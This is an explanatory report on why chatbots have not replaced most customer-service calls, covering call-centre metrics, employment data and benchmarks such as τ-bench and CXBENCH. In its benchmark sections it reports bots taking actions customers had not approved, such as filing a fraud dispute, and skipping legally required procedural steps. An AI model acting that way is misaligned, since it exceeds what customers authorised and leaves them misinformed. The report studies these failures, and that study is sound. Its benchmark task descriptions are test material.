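# Why chatbots have not replaced most customer-service calls

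## How a customer-service call is handled and what replacing it means

Customer service is the help that companies and public bodies give to the people who buy from them or depend on them, such as answering questions, correcting bills, changing bookings and taking complaints. Much of it happens by telephone in call centres, where employees called representatives take calls one at a time. Firms have tried to automate this work for decades, first with recorded menus and lately with service bots, software that talks to customers by text or voice and may act on their accounts. Language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots, now pass most simulated customer-service tasks, but most firms still employ people to answer the phone, and few have cut staff because of AI. The size of the gap between performance in simulations and replacement of staff depends on what a call involves and what is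 counted.

### From dialling to closure

Suppose a traveller phones an airline to change a flight. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes how equipment handles a similar call, and the stages are still recognisable. The phone network passes the dialled number and the caller's own number to the airline's switchboard. An interactive voice response system, or phone menu, then lists options and takes replies by keypad or speech. Some callers, such as those who only want to know whether a flight is on time, get their answer from the menu and hang up.

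The traveller needs more than that, so the menu collects a booking reference or account number to identify the caller. At banks this step could average 30 seconds, often longer than the wait that followed. A call distributor then routes the call by matching the caller's language and request to the skills of the representatives on shift. If nobody suitable is free, the caller waits in a queue, and some callers hang up before they reach the front.

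When a representative picks up, the customer's record may already be on the screen, because the system has matched the phone number to a database. The representative talks and types at the same time. To change a travel booking, for example, they read the reservation, check the fare rules, quote a charge, make the change and take the payment. This information is often spread across several systems. The IRS, the US tax agency, finished giving its main telephone staff a combined research view of taxpayer data only in February 2026, according to its replies in Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. It was still working to bring call notes into the same place.

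After the caller hangs up, the representative writes notes and processes whatever the caller asked for. AI already does part of this work. *Why AI Isn't The Silver Bullet For Customer Service — Yet*, from the research firm Forrester, describes software that drafts the notes for the representative to edit. If the representative could not settle the matter, the call moves to a colleague or the customer calls again later, so one problem can easily produce three calls.

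### What different bots can do

A scripted bot follows a decision tree that people wrote in advance. The phone menu is the oldest example, and many website chatbots work the same way. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes one at T-Tech that covered 29 kinds of request about a referral programme through 20 fixed scenarios. Such a bot is predictable but fails when the customer's need or wording falls outside the tree. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found 29 replies and 44 keywords or questions where an IRS chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the taxpayer had typed.

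A language-model bot that answers from documents searches the firm's help articles and rules for relevant passages and composes a reply from them. Because it doesn't follow a fixed tree, it copes much better with unexpected wording. But it can only give information. It can explain when the airline refunds a ticket, and the traveller must still get the refund from someone else. T-Tech's newer bot goes slightly further. It has seven read-only tools, which are functions in the company's software that let it look up a customer's applications and offers without changing anything. Requests that need a change go to a person.

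A bot that acts has tools to make changes, such as issuing a refund or moving a booking. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model bot of this kind on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Until then, a scripted bot had sorted requests by type and passed on those it could not settle. Fewer than one in ten chats were standardised enough for the acting bot, and a representative supervised each of those.

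An automated phone system does not need a language model to act on a caller's request. Phone menus were moving money between bank accounts in 2003, and since 2022 the IRS has had a voice bot that lets callers set up a payment plan once they have proved their identity. A language model adds flexibility about which step comes next, but this brings a risk of missing a step. To replace a representative, a bot has to carry out the procedure as well as the conversation. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan application, for which the lender prescribes an identity check, then credit, financial and risk assessments, then a decision. A bot that approves the loan without the risk assessment gives the applicant what he wanted but breaks the lender's rules.

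### What the measures count

Call centres judge all of this with a few figures, most of them older than language models. The basic unit is a contact, which is one call, chat or message from a customer about an issue.

Containment is the share of chatbot contacts that end without a transfer to a person, whether or not the bot solved the problem. It is popular partly because it is easy to log and partly because companies gain financially from higher containment. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists it among the most common measures in the industry and cites a business case in which 25% containment was worth more than $13 million over three years.

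Resolution is the share of contacts that solve the customer's problem. Transfer logs don't record whether a problem was solved, so firms estimate resolution by surveying customers, listening to a sample of calls, or checking who comes back. Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 73% had used self-service at some point, but that self-service fully resolved only 14% of issues, and only 36% of the issues that customers called "very simple". The survey covers self-service of every kind and predates the current bots, so it is better evidence of the gap between use and resolution than of what a bot can do today.

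The IRS also records resolved and deflected chats together. When a human employee finishes a live chat, they choose one of three closing codes. One code, "resolved or deflected", covers both a satisfied taxpayer and one the employee sent to another department. The agency leaves out chats that taxpayers abandon before reaching anyone. TIGTA included them and calculated a resolved share of 46% for 2023 and 2024. The same counts give 58% without them, though the auditors considered the underlying data unreliable.

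A repeat contact is a new contact about the same issue within a set period, often seven days, and it suggests that the earlier one failed. Judging a bot by its repeat rate requires a baseline, such as the rate for human staff. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to a repeat within seven days, and people handled nearly all of those chats. A bot with a 40% repeat rate may therefore be no worse than the staff it replaces.

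Handle time is the time a representative spends talking, keeping the customer on hold, and finishing the paperwork for a contact. It is accurate only if representatives close each contact when they finish it. IRS reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three, and the agency's technicians suspected that staff were leaving finished chats open, which inflated the handle times.

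Escalation means moving a contact from the bot to a representative. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) distinguishes a warm transfer, in which the context travels with the customer, from a cold one, in which the customer starts again. It reports that bots mostly make cold transfers, which customers dislike enough to accept a longer wait for a warm one. Microsoft's dashboard for bots separates transfers that the customer requested from those that followed a technical failure, too many failed attempts at a question, or a business rule, and it logs abandoned sessions separately. Counts of escalations can mislead. In a live test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a redesigned assistant cut the share of replies that offered a person from 9.6% to 2.5%, and the share that routed the customer to one on request from 5.6% to 3.1%, but actual handoffs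 fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%.

### A thousand callers

To compare these measures, suppose a firm receives 1,000 calls. Its bot contains 600 and transfers the other 400. Of the 600 contained callers, 120 give up and 90 call back later about the same problem, so the bot solves the problem for 390. The contained calls are easier and would have taken a representative 4 minutes each, while the transferred calls take 9. Without the bot, representatives would have spent 6,000 minutes on the 1,000 calls.

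| What happens to the caller | Callers | Minutes for a representative | Share of the 6,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 390 | 1,560 | 26% |
| Caller gives up | 120 | 480 | 8% |
| Caller rings back | 90 | 360 | 6% |
| Bot transfers the call | 400 | 3,600 | 60% |

On a single day, containment is 60%, the bot's resolution rate is 39%, and the calls it resolved made up 26% of the original work.

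The firm's own saving is a little larger than 26%. If the 90 returning callers reach a representative and take 4 minutes each, the staff work 3,960 minutes, a drop of 34%. Eight points of that drop come from customers who gave up, and the firm can't tell them apart from customers the bot helped by looking at its payroll. Average handle time rises from 6 minutes to about 8 because the short calls are no longer in the average, even though no representative has slowed down.

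### Share of contacts, share of minutes, share of jobs

"AI has replaced 60% of our customer service" could thus refer to contacts, to working minutes or to jobs.

A trial at T-Tech shows that staff time can fall by less than the share of conversations that reach staff. The company randomly assigned customers to its scripted bot or to a language-model bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations that closed without a person was 63.3% with the scripted bot and 80.8% with the language-model bot, so the share that reached a person fell by almost half. Staff time per customer fell by only 30.4%, which means that the average time staff spent on each conversation they handled rose from about 299 seconds to 376. The most likely reason is that the language-model bot took over the quicker cases, though some customers may also have reached staff with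 added confusion to clear up. In reporting the trial, Stoianov and colleagues caution that a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one. Within five days, 39.8% of customers who had used the language-model bot were in touch again, compared with 42.7% of those who had used the scripted bot.

A chatbot that reduces phone minutes may not reduce jobs by the same proportion. Gans and colleagues give the example of a centre that receives 2,850 one-minute calls every half hour, enough to keep 95 people talking constantly. It puts 100 people on the phones, because callers would wait too long if nobody were ever idle, and employs 200, because each spends only half the day taking calls. If they spent the other half on work that a bot doesn't affect, a 34% cut in phone minutes would save 17% of paid time. A firm can also use the saved time for something other than reducing its payroll. In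 a mathematical model by Dada and colleagues, adding a chatbot does not always reduce the optimal number of staff, and may instead make it worthwhile for them to give each customer better service.

At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), automation handled about 300,000 calls a month on the national phone line in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, when a new system could answer 74 common questions, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general. Automation's share of the callers served rose from roughly 9% to about half, but the total number served also grew by 65%, to 68 million. By subtraction, employees served around 38 million callers in the first year and 33 million in the second, a fall of about 12% (the auditors did not check the 2024 figures). The phone staff shrank from about 4,700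 to just over 4,000 by June 2025, during a restructuring of the whole agency. *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (Government Executive, 2025) reports that in July the SSA began assigning about 1,000 people a day from its local offices to answer the national line, while its commissioner was publicly promoting the automated service.

It is hard to know how many of the automated calls resolved the caller's issue, because the SSA's post-call survey goes only to people who spoke with an employee. Of those who answered, 87% reported that their issue was resolved on the first contact.

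The main figure that firms and vendors report is usually containment, or a similar share of contacts. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) describes containment as the number by which businesses judge a chatbot. Vendors that advertise resolution may define it generously. The software company Intercom counts a contact with its bot, Fin, as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. By that definition, the 120 callers who gave up in the invented example would count as resolved if they had not asked for more help, and the bot's rate would rise from 39% to at least 51%.

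Readers tend to take claims about automating calls as claims about replacing workers. An executive at the software company Zendesk told Communications of the ACM, in *Automating Call Centers with AI*, that he believed in "80% automation", which the article then described as 80% human replacement. Gans and colleagues reported in 2003 that phone menus already fully served roughly 80% of the calls to many banking call centres, at a time when analysts put the growth of the American call-centre workforce at more than 8% a year.

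## How much of the work people still do

Figures from T-Tech and the SSA show that people no longer answer most contacts at those two organisations. For whole industries and countries, the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from surveys of managers and counts of employees, which measure how much work is left for people, not how many contacts bots handle.

Judging by the number of call-centre workers, people still do most of the work. The best available estimate puts the global workforce about 5% below its late-2023 peak, and the cuts that managers attribute to AI are even smaller.

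### Few firms have cut staff, but many have stopped hiring

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisation had cut representatives because of AI. Those organisations had cut 16.7% of the workforce on average over the previous 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size and the other 79% made no such cuts, AI would have reduced staff overall by about 3.5%.

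In a survey from the year before, almost the same share had reduced staff because of AI: 20% of the 321 leaders Gartner (2025) asked in October 2025. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. But according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), over 80% of organisations expected to reduce the number of representatives, and 91% of leaders were under pressure from executives to adopt AI.

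In the newer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving representatives to other parts of the business, while 20% used forced reductions. A freeze shrinks a call centre quickly because so many people leave. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts annual turnover in US contact centres at 30% to 45%. At 30%, a centre with 100 representatives could make the average 16.7% cut within 18 months without layoffs by leaving about four in ten vacancies unfilled.

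In October, 21% of leaders said that AI had reduced their staff, but that figure is hard to interpret because a manager whose team shrank as people left may not call that a cut due to AI. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 63% of leaders were shrinking frontline staff gradually through attrition, while 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned them by the end of March 2027. Gartner also found that 85% were adding to representatives' duties, so some of the time that AI saves goes into other work.

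In the survey of 275 leaders, 7% said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. In February Gartner (2026) forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, and its analysts regard the new figures as early support for that forecast. The published figures don't show how many of the organisations that rehired had cut staff because of AI, but if all of them had, a third of those that cut have now rehired. A firm that rehires a few people after a large cut also counts the same as one that restores its whole team.

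### A falling count worldwide

In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising year on year in every previous quarter since 2009. The latest fall is the steepest, and the decline began in high-income countries.

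The company builds these counts from online professional profiles. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains that the company assigns each profile to an occupation and a country, then weights it to account for how likely such a person is to have a profile. If a quarter of German nurses have one, each German nurse's profile counts as four people. For the United States, the company estimates these likelihoods by comparing its profiles with detailed official employment figures. For other countries, it extrapolates by multiplying a rate for the occupation by a rate for the country, assuming the two are independent. Because people are slow to update their profiles after changing or losing a job, the company also uses a model to predict recent moves that don't yet appear.

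The assumption of independence could fail for call centres. In lower-income countries these jobs are a common way into formal office work, so call-centre workers there may be more likely to post a profile than the formula assumes. If the formula puts that likelihood at 20% in some country and the true figure is 40%, each profile counts as five people instead of two and a half, and the estimate is double the real workforce. A constant error would not distort the country's growth rate, but it would give the country too much weight in the world total. The estimates for the newest quarters, which show the steepest fall, also depend most on the model that predicts missing moves.

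In the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, the economist Chen Yeh compared several private estimates of monthly US job gains and losses with the official ones for 2022 to 2025. Revelio Labs' estimates had the right direction in about 90% of months, but came within 25% of the official number in only 23% of them. The comparison covers all US jobs and does not assess call centres separately. Still, it is a reason to trust the eight quarters of decline more than the exact size of any one fall.

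### Growth in the Philippines, and a weaker case for India

In the Philippines, the world's largest hub for outsourced voice work, the contact-centre and business-process segment grew by roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, to 1.68 million. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports these industry figures. The wider outsourcing industry, which includes IT services, employed about 1.9 million.

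The industry association expects that total to reach 1.96 million by the end of 2026. However, Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, reports that the association has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below current employment. The association's president attributed the cut to AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines global success* (2025) cites a World Bank report in which two-thirds of the country's exporters of digital services said they were implementing AI, though only a quarter had seen a change in the structure of jobs.

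Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is causing the growth by making call-centre work cheaper, so that companies buy more of it. His evidence for India is weak. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Slok cites a fall in India's national unemployment rate from around 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. That rate covers the whole labour force, so it could easily fall even while call centres were shrinking. Slok's figure for Philippine call centres, nearly 2 million, also appears to be the total for the whole outsourcing industry.

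Demand can grow while automation limits hiring. Sellers reports that the analyst firm Cavell projects the number of contact-centre representatives worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and that automation will keep another 1.9 million jobs from being created. Revelio Labs, by contrast, already measures a decline.

### Losses in the United States

The US government counts customer service representatives as an occupation, so its figures don't depend on online profiles. The number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. That one-year percentage fall is almost as large as the one Revelio Labs estimates for call-centre jobs worldwide since their peak.

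The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* counts 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 and projects a loss of 141,800, or 5%, by 2035. That ten-year loss is barely larger than the occupation's loss in the year to May 2025. The bureau also expects about 289,500 openings a year as people leave, roughly twenty times the average annual loss, so employers could make the projected cuts without layoffs.

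The forecast is mild partly because the bureau is cautious about new technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes its adjustments for technology as conservative and says the bureau makes them when, for example, there is convincing evidence of a long-term change. The bureau's previous forecast was for 2,673,300 representatives in 2034, according to Lewis in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a post on the blog of a company that sells voice bots. That forecast quickly became outdated, as the bureau's own figure for 2025 is already slightly lower.

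The same post gives the loss between 2024 and 2025 as more than 218,000 jobs, which is probably a mistake. The post appears to subtract the 2025 figure in the bureau's survey of employers from the 2024 figure in the bureau's projections, which run higher than the survey. The survey alone shows the fall of 130,180 jobs given above.

### Why the counts disagree

| Source | Who it counts | Period | Change |
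|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide, estimated from online profiles | Since December 2023 | −5.3% |
| The Straits Times, from the industry association | Contact-centre and business-process staff in the Philippines | 2025 | about +3.7% |
| Daily Herald, from official data | Customer service representatives in the United States | Year to May 2025 | −4.8% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Customer service representatives in the United States | 2025 to 2035, projected | −5% |

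Some of the jobs lost in the United States may have moved to the Philippines. About three-quarters of the Philippine industry's clients are in the United States, and low wages help its workers compete with bots as well as with American staff. But the Philippine segment added fewer than half as many jobs as the United States lost, and some of the new jobs are in back offices or serve clients elsewhere. Moving jobs between countries also can't explain a fall in the world total, unless Revelio Labs has misjudged the weights. American proposals to discourage offshoring could soon affect the Philippine count too, because they may lead clients to postpone expansion there regardless of what bots can do.

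The US call-centre industry could shrink sharply without affecting most customer service jobs. Most American customer service representatives work directly for the company whose customers they serve, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics places only 8% of them in business support services, the group of industries that includes call centres. The official US definition of the telephone call centre industry covers establishments that handle calls for clients or for other sites of the same company, and it also includes telemarketing.

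PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reports much larger figures from Goldman Sachs for call centres, where employment is 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. These figures include jobs that were expected but never created. A workforce that was on course to grow from 100 to 130 but now stands at 95 is 27% below trend, though it has lost only 5% of its jobs.

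### Whether AI caused the falls

The best evidence that AI has held down call-centre employment comes from comparing call centres with similar work. Revelio Labs found that call-centre headcount in middle-income countries followed the same trend as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT launched in late 2022. It then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general slump in office jobs would not explain this, but a change specific to customer service, such as better websites and apps, might.

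In the United States, it is harder to rule out a general slump in office jobs as a reason for cuts to customer-service representatives. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have cut jobs on net over three years, despite solid economic growth. Firms that were reducing all their office staff would have cut some representatives even without chatbots.

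The share of a job that AI could do is a poor predictor of how employment in that job will change. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its highest category of exposure to AI, yet projects that the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. Studies of many occupations have also found little effect on jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), published by Apollo, examined 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and detected no effect on employment, although wage growth weakened after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most. However, an average over hundreds of occupations could hide a decline in one of them.

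The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI doesn't show how many jobs it has replaced either. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 60,000 a year across all occupations, less than half the number of jobs that American customer service alone lost in the year to May 2025. Companies can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and they rarely have to explain a vacancy they leave unfilled. Weak hiring does seem important. The Straits Times cites a Stanford study of US payrolls in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers, largely because firms hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive and make no claim about cause.

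Even when AI does cause a fall in headcount, bots may not have taken over calls. The Straits Times also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the workload stayed constant, a firm could then manage with 13% fewer representatives while people still handled every contact. A firm may also freeze hiring because it expects a bot to work. Headcount then falls before the bot has resolved anything, and the firm may have to rehire if the bot performs poorly.

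Headcount can also understate automation. If contacts grew by 10% while staff fell by 5%, and each representative handled as many contacts as before, the share of contacts that people handled would drop by about 14%. To separate these effects, a firm has to track contacts, staff time and vacancies together and compare customers who get the bot with customers who don't. T-Tech's short trial made this comparison for contacts and staff time.

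## What customer-service benchmarks test and what they leave out

Few firms publish trials like T-Tech's, so most public evidence of what service bots can do comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, which lets developers compare a new model with older ones. On one widely used test of technical support by text, leading models' scores rose from 49% in June 2025 to over 99% in February 2026.

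It is tempting to conclude that a firm could hand most of its contacts to such a bot. The full argument from a high score to replacing representatives has five premises:

1. The bot solves most of the tasks in the test.
2. The tasks resemble the contacts that the firm receives.
3. A pass in the test means that the bot did what the firm needs.
4. The firm can tell which contacts to give the bot, and can put things right when the bot fails.
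5. Handling contacts this way costs less than paying representatives.

A bot can score 99% on a benchmark and still not replace any workers if one of the other premises is false. Benchmarks provide evidence about the tasks and the pass mark, but whether a firm can sort its customer contacts and save money depends on its own operations.

### How τ-bench marks a conversation

Sierra, a company that sells service bots, released τ-bench ("tau-bench") in June 2024. The bot under test receives a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules, and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and bookings. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the bot can't see, describe who the customer is and what they want.

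The bot and the customer exchange messages while the bot looks up and changes records in a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. A single wrong booking or unnecessary refund fails the task. In some tasks, the program also checks whether the bot told the customer a particular fact.

This marking takes little work and doesn't require anyone to judge how well the conversation went, and a bot gets credit for refusing when it should. For example, the airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the traveller changes or cancels the booking. A traveller who wants compensation but intends to keep the booking should get nothing, so the database should be unchanged at the end.

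The airline set has 50 tasks and the retail set has 115. In both, only the bot can change anything. But in technical support the customer has to do some of the work, so *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom set in which the simulated customer has a simulated phone.

Suppose the customer complains that mobile data doesn't work. Before the conversation starts, the test software puts the phone into airplane mode and switches off roaming on the account. The bot has access to the account and can turn roaming on, but it has no access to the phone, so it has to ask the customer to read out the status bar, work out that airplane mode is on, and get the customer to turn it off. The test software then checks whether mobile data works.

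The test software combines small faults like these into 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Because the software creates every fault and has a fix for each, it can confirm that a task is solvable and that the problem persists until the last step.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A year later, Barres and colleagues measured success rates of 34% for GPT-4.1, 42% for o4-mini and 49% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the telecom tasks. Guiding the customer was a large part of the difficulty, since success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the bot controlled the phone directly.

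By early 2026 the telecom set had become too easy to separate the best models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the technical summary published with the model, reports scores of 99.3% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 98.7% for GPT-5.2. A model that scores 99.3% fails, on average, less than one of the 114 tasks per run. Retail scores in the same table range from 82.0% for GPT-5.2 to 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT‑5.5 scored 98.0% on telecom without any tuning of the bot's instructions.

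These figures come from the companies that make the models, and test settings vary. For instance, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, while *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks are also public, so models may have been trained on some of them. A gap of one point between two models therefore means little. But the rise from 49% to 99% is so large that different settings probably don't explain most of it, and bots now solve most of the tasks on these tests.

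### Faulty tasks in the airline set

The airline scores stayed low for longer, partly because many of the tasks had errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a Princeton University leaderboard, lists faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require flight cancellations that the policy forbids. Some tasks are ambiguous, and others are impossible because they involve dates in the past.

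In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon audited the benchmark tasks and found one whose answer key breaks the airline's rule about compensation for delays. The key requires the bot to send a $150 certificate to a traveller who doesn't want to change or cancel the flight, so a bot must break the policy to pass. In a retail task, the key requires the bot to exchange an item for an identical one, although the shop's rules allow exchanges only for a different option.

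The original airline scores made bots look considerably worse than they were. A bot that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed all the faulty ones would score only 52%. The highest accuracy on Princeton's HAL leaderboard is 58.8% for the full set but 83.1% for the sound tasks.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a new version from March 2026, includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* reports more than 75 corrections to airline and retail tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not comparable. The errors are also a warning for firms that want to test their own bots. Sierra wrote both the policy and the answers for a small invented airline, and still made errors in nearly half the tasks. A real airline has more rules, and different departments may have written them.

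### One success or eight in a row

Most published scores are pass^1, the share of tasks a bot solves in a single attempt. Language models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so τ-bench also measures consistency with pass^k, the share of tasks a bot solves in all k attempts.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For each task, they calculate what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes. They then average over the tasks:

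pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If a bot solves a task in three of four attempts, there are six pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeed in three of them. The task therefore counts as 3/6, or 50%, in the pass^2 average, 75% in pass^1, and 0% in pass^4.

Bots with the same pass^1 can have very different values of pass^8, as these invented examples show:

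| The bot's chance of solving each task | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, the probability of eight straight successes is 0.9^8, or 43%. In the second, that probability is 100% for half the tasks and 0.8^8, or about 17%, for the other half, so the average is 58%.

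Each customer normally gets one attempt, so if customers' requests match the tasks, all three bots leave about 100 customers in every 1,000 with their problem unsolved, whatever their pass^8. The bots differ in what the firm can do about those failures. If a bot always fails on the same tenth of requests, the firm can send those requests to people instead. If every request has the same 10% chance of failure, sorting requests by type doesn't help, and the firm has to catch mistakes as they happen or afterwards.

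Real bots fall between these extremes. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which is encouraging for a firm that can work out in advance which requests the bot will handle reliably.

### How closely the tasks resemble real contacts

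The telecom tasks are more predictable than real technical support. They cover three kinds of complaint: no service, no mobile data, and trouble with picture messages. Barres and colleagues had language models write the bot's troubleshooting manual from the tasks and their solutions, then refined it by hand. It therefore fits the problems in the test, whereas a phone company's manual has to work for faults that nobody has seen before.

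The simulated customers are also unusually cooperative. They report what the phone shows and carry out the steps the bot requests. About a third of them play someone with little technical knowledge, but real customers may also skip a step and say they did it, or lose patience and hang up. Simulated customers also make mistakes, which may cause some of the bots' failures. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16% for the simulated customers in the telecom test, with 6% critical errors, and 40% for those in the older retail test, with 12% critical errors.

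The mix of tasks also does not match any firm's mix of customer requests. Barres and colleagues chose the 114 telecom tasks to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults in each task, not to reflect how often customers report them. The mix affects the score because the score is an average. Suppose a bot solves 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. It would score 72.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. It would solve 90.5% of requests at a firm where 90% are easy, and 59% at a firm where 80% are hard.

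Another simplification is that the bot has the complete policy from the start. At a bank or an insurer, the rules for a single request may be scattered across many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with an invented bank that has 698 documents about its products and internal procedures. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The bot can use 51 of the tools only after it finds them mentioned in the documents.

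In one task, a customer has lost a wallet with bank cards in it and asks the bot to freeze a card. The rules for that card, combined with its transaction history, require the bot to cancel it instead. A bot that freezes the card fails the task, even though the request seems reasonable.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the models those documents at the start, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still solved only 39.7%. The models often failed to combine the rules in the documents correctly or to carry out all the steps.

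Scores have since doubled. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Its pass^4 was 20.6%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.2 in March. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports independent runs of the same test. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led it with 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The settings may differ from Sierra's, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

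Sierra's comparison of strong and weak models suggests that the improvement came from better searching. Weaker models tend to search once, at the start, and then work with what they found. Stronger models search again when the customer mentions something new, such as a medical emergency, that could make another procedure relevant. They also search more precisely, with GPT-5.5 making 9.1 searches per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Another common failure was to complete the right actions and then add one the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

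The share of a real bank's contacts that bots could handle may be higher or lower than the 51% score. Many real contacts are much simpler than a task that draws on 18 documents. But the invented bank is also easier than a real one in some ways. Shi and colleagues generated its documents from a single structured database, partly to prevent accidental contradictions, and two reviewers checked that each task was solvable. A real bank's documents may be out of date or disagree with each other. All of these scores are for text, and spoken versions of the older tasks, in a test called τ-Voice, have proved harder.

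### The right result by the wrong procedure

Checking the final database shows whether the bot made the right changes, but it shows little about what the bot told the customer or whether it had permission to act. At a bank or an insurer, a mistake in either can break the law.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately. The benchmark, published in October and partly funded by the call-centre software company Genesys, has 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The tasks draw on 53 rules, most of them from regulations.

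One of the rules comes from Regulation E, which covers errors in electronic payments in the United States. Suppose a cash machine gives a customer $60 but takes $100 from the account, and the customer reports this by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, it must tell the customer so during the call and give the address for the letter. A bot that skips this step can still file exactly the same dispute as a bot that follows it. A check of the database would pass both, although the first bot's customer wouldn't know that the bank is waiting for a letter.

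Yu and colleagues ran seven models on the 120 tasks, which gave 840 conversations. The bot reached the correct result in 69.3% of them, but reached it and also followed the required procedure in only 13.8%. So four out of five conversations that would have passed a check of the result alone contained at least one procedural failure. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of conversations ended with the correct result but only 5.7% met both standards. In healthcare, the bots reached the correct result in only 13.6% of conversations.

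The models tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-flash, Qwen3.5-plus and Qwen3.6-plus. Several of these are small or cheap versions, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini raises the share that met both standards only from 13.8% to 15.7%, and the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 21.7%. But none of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested, and scores on the banking documents doubled within nine months. The results are therefore better evidence that a bot can follow a faulty procedure and still reach the correct outcome than of how often the best current bots do so.

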